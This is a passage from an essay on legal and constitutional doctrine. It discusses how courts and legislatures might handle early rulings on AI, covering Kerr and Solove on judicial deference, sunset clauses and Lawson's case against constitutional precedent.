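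Narrow rulings leave courts room to learn, but they give the next company less guidance, and they don't always stay narrow. The Court called *Carpenter* narrow but built a broader rule on it in *Chatrie*. A judge who wants to keep a ruling on AI narrow could state which facts about the system the result depends on, so that later courts can see when those facts have changed.

### Letting legislatures go first

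Kerr (2004), in *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies*, criticizes the popular view that judges should lead when technology threatens privacy. He wants courts to be cautious while a technology is changing and to consider letting legislatures write the main rules. He uses *Kyllo* as an example because the Court went beyond the thermal imager in that case and announced a rule for any sense-enhancing technology "not in general use", including devices nobody had invented yet.

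He argues that judges are badly placed to understand a technology, foresee its development or predict the effects of a rule. He repeated the point in a blog post, *The Fourth Amendment, New Technologies, and the Case for Caution*, after some justices struggled to understand pagers during a Supreme Court argument.

Solove (2005), in *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference*, accepts that statutes are better than no protection. But he thinks they protect people less well than the Fourth Amendment would, and that courts should not leave gaps for legislatures to fill. He also disagrees with Kerr about the cause of those gaps, arguing that courts have struggled with information of all kinds, including paper records held by a company. If he is right, waiting for a technology to settle won't solve the problem.

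The history of wiretapping gives Kerr and Solove each some support. In Kerr's favor, Solove acknowledges that the Wiretap Act of 1968 often protects people more than the Fourth Amendment does. But the courts acted first, and the Act's drafters used *Katz* and another 1967 decision as a guide.

The tax cases show the risk of relying on Congress. In *Quill* the Court invited Congress to act, but 26 years later Congress still had not changed the rule. Courts must also decide the cases that arrive in the meantime. According to *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's later book on digital searches, Kerr himself mostly relies on analogies to older cases and carries over the old rules where he can.

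### Laws that expire or require review

A legislature can give a law an end date, so that it lapses unless lawmakers renew it. The rule's supporters then have to act to keep it, rather than its opponents having to act to remove it. A milder version requires regular review. American copyright law bans breaking digital locks, for example, but every three years the Librarian of Congress decides which uses to exempt.

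An expiration date does not guarantee that legislators will review a law carefully. In 1965 Congress required certain states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules, under a part of the Voting Rights Act set to expire after five years. In 2006 it renewed this part for 25 years but still chose the places using data from the 1960s and 1970s. The Supreme Court struck down the formula for choosing them in 2013 because it no longer reflected current conditions. An AI safety rule with an expiration date could also lapse while the danger remains, if a divided legislature fails to renew it in time.

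Judges do not normally put end dates on constitutional holdings. The nearest example is a 2003 decision on race in university admissions, in which the US Supreme Court said it expected such preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years. It ruled against them in 2023, five years before that period ended.

### Lawson's case against constitutional precedent

In *The Constitutional Case Against Precedent*, Lawson argues that the Supreme Court should not treat its earlier constitutional decisions as binding at all. He starts from *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), which established that judges must disregard a statute that conflicts with the Constitution, because the Constitution is the higher law. He reasons that if a law passed by both houses of Congress must give way to the Constitution, an earlier opinion by a few judges must too.

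Under Lawson's view, a court's judgment still binds the parties, and judges may follow an earlier opinion that persuades them, just as they may follow a good brief. He leaves open whether lower courts must obey higher ones. But the Supreme Court could abandon a first ruling on AI as soon as it thought the ruling wrong, without working through the *Janus* factors. Lawson does not accept predictability as a reason to keep such a ruling, because he thinks its value shows only what a well-designed constitution might say.

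Lawson's argument depends on constitutional questions having right answers that judges can find. Lawson accepts this, and replies that if they had none, judges would have no basis for striking down statutes either. But some questions may have clear answers while others do not. The question of whether model weights are speech is unlikely to have one, so Lawson's argument is weakest in the cases where a first ruling on a new technology would matter most.

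In *Mostly Unconstitutional*, Lawson (2007) softened his conclusion about when the Court may rely on precedent from "never" to "mostly never". He argues that the Court may rely on a precedent if it is the best available evidence of the right answer, which requires that the earlier judges made an honest and skilled effort to answer the right question. A ruling that misunderstood how an AI system works would probably fail that test.

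Justice Clarence Thomas has come close to Lawson's position, writing in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that the Court should not follow demonstrably erroneous decisions. Most justices give precedent more weight. In *Wayfair*, all nine thought *Bellas Hess* was wrong, but four would still have kept it.
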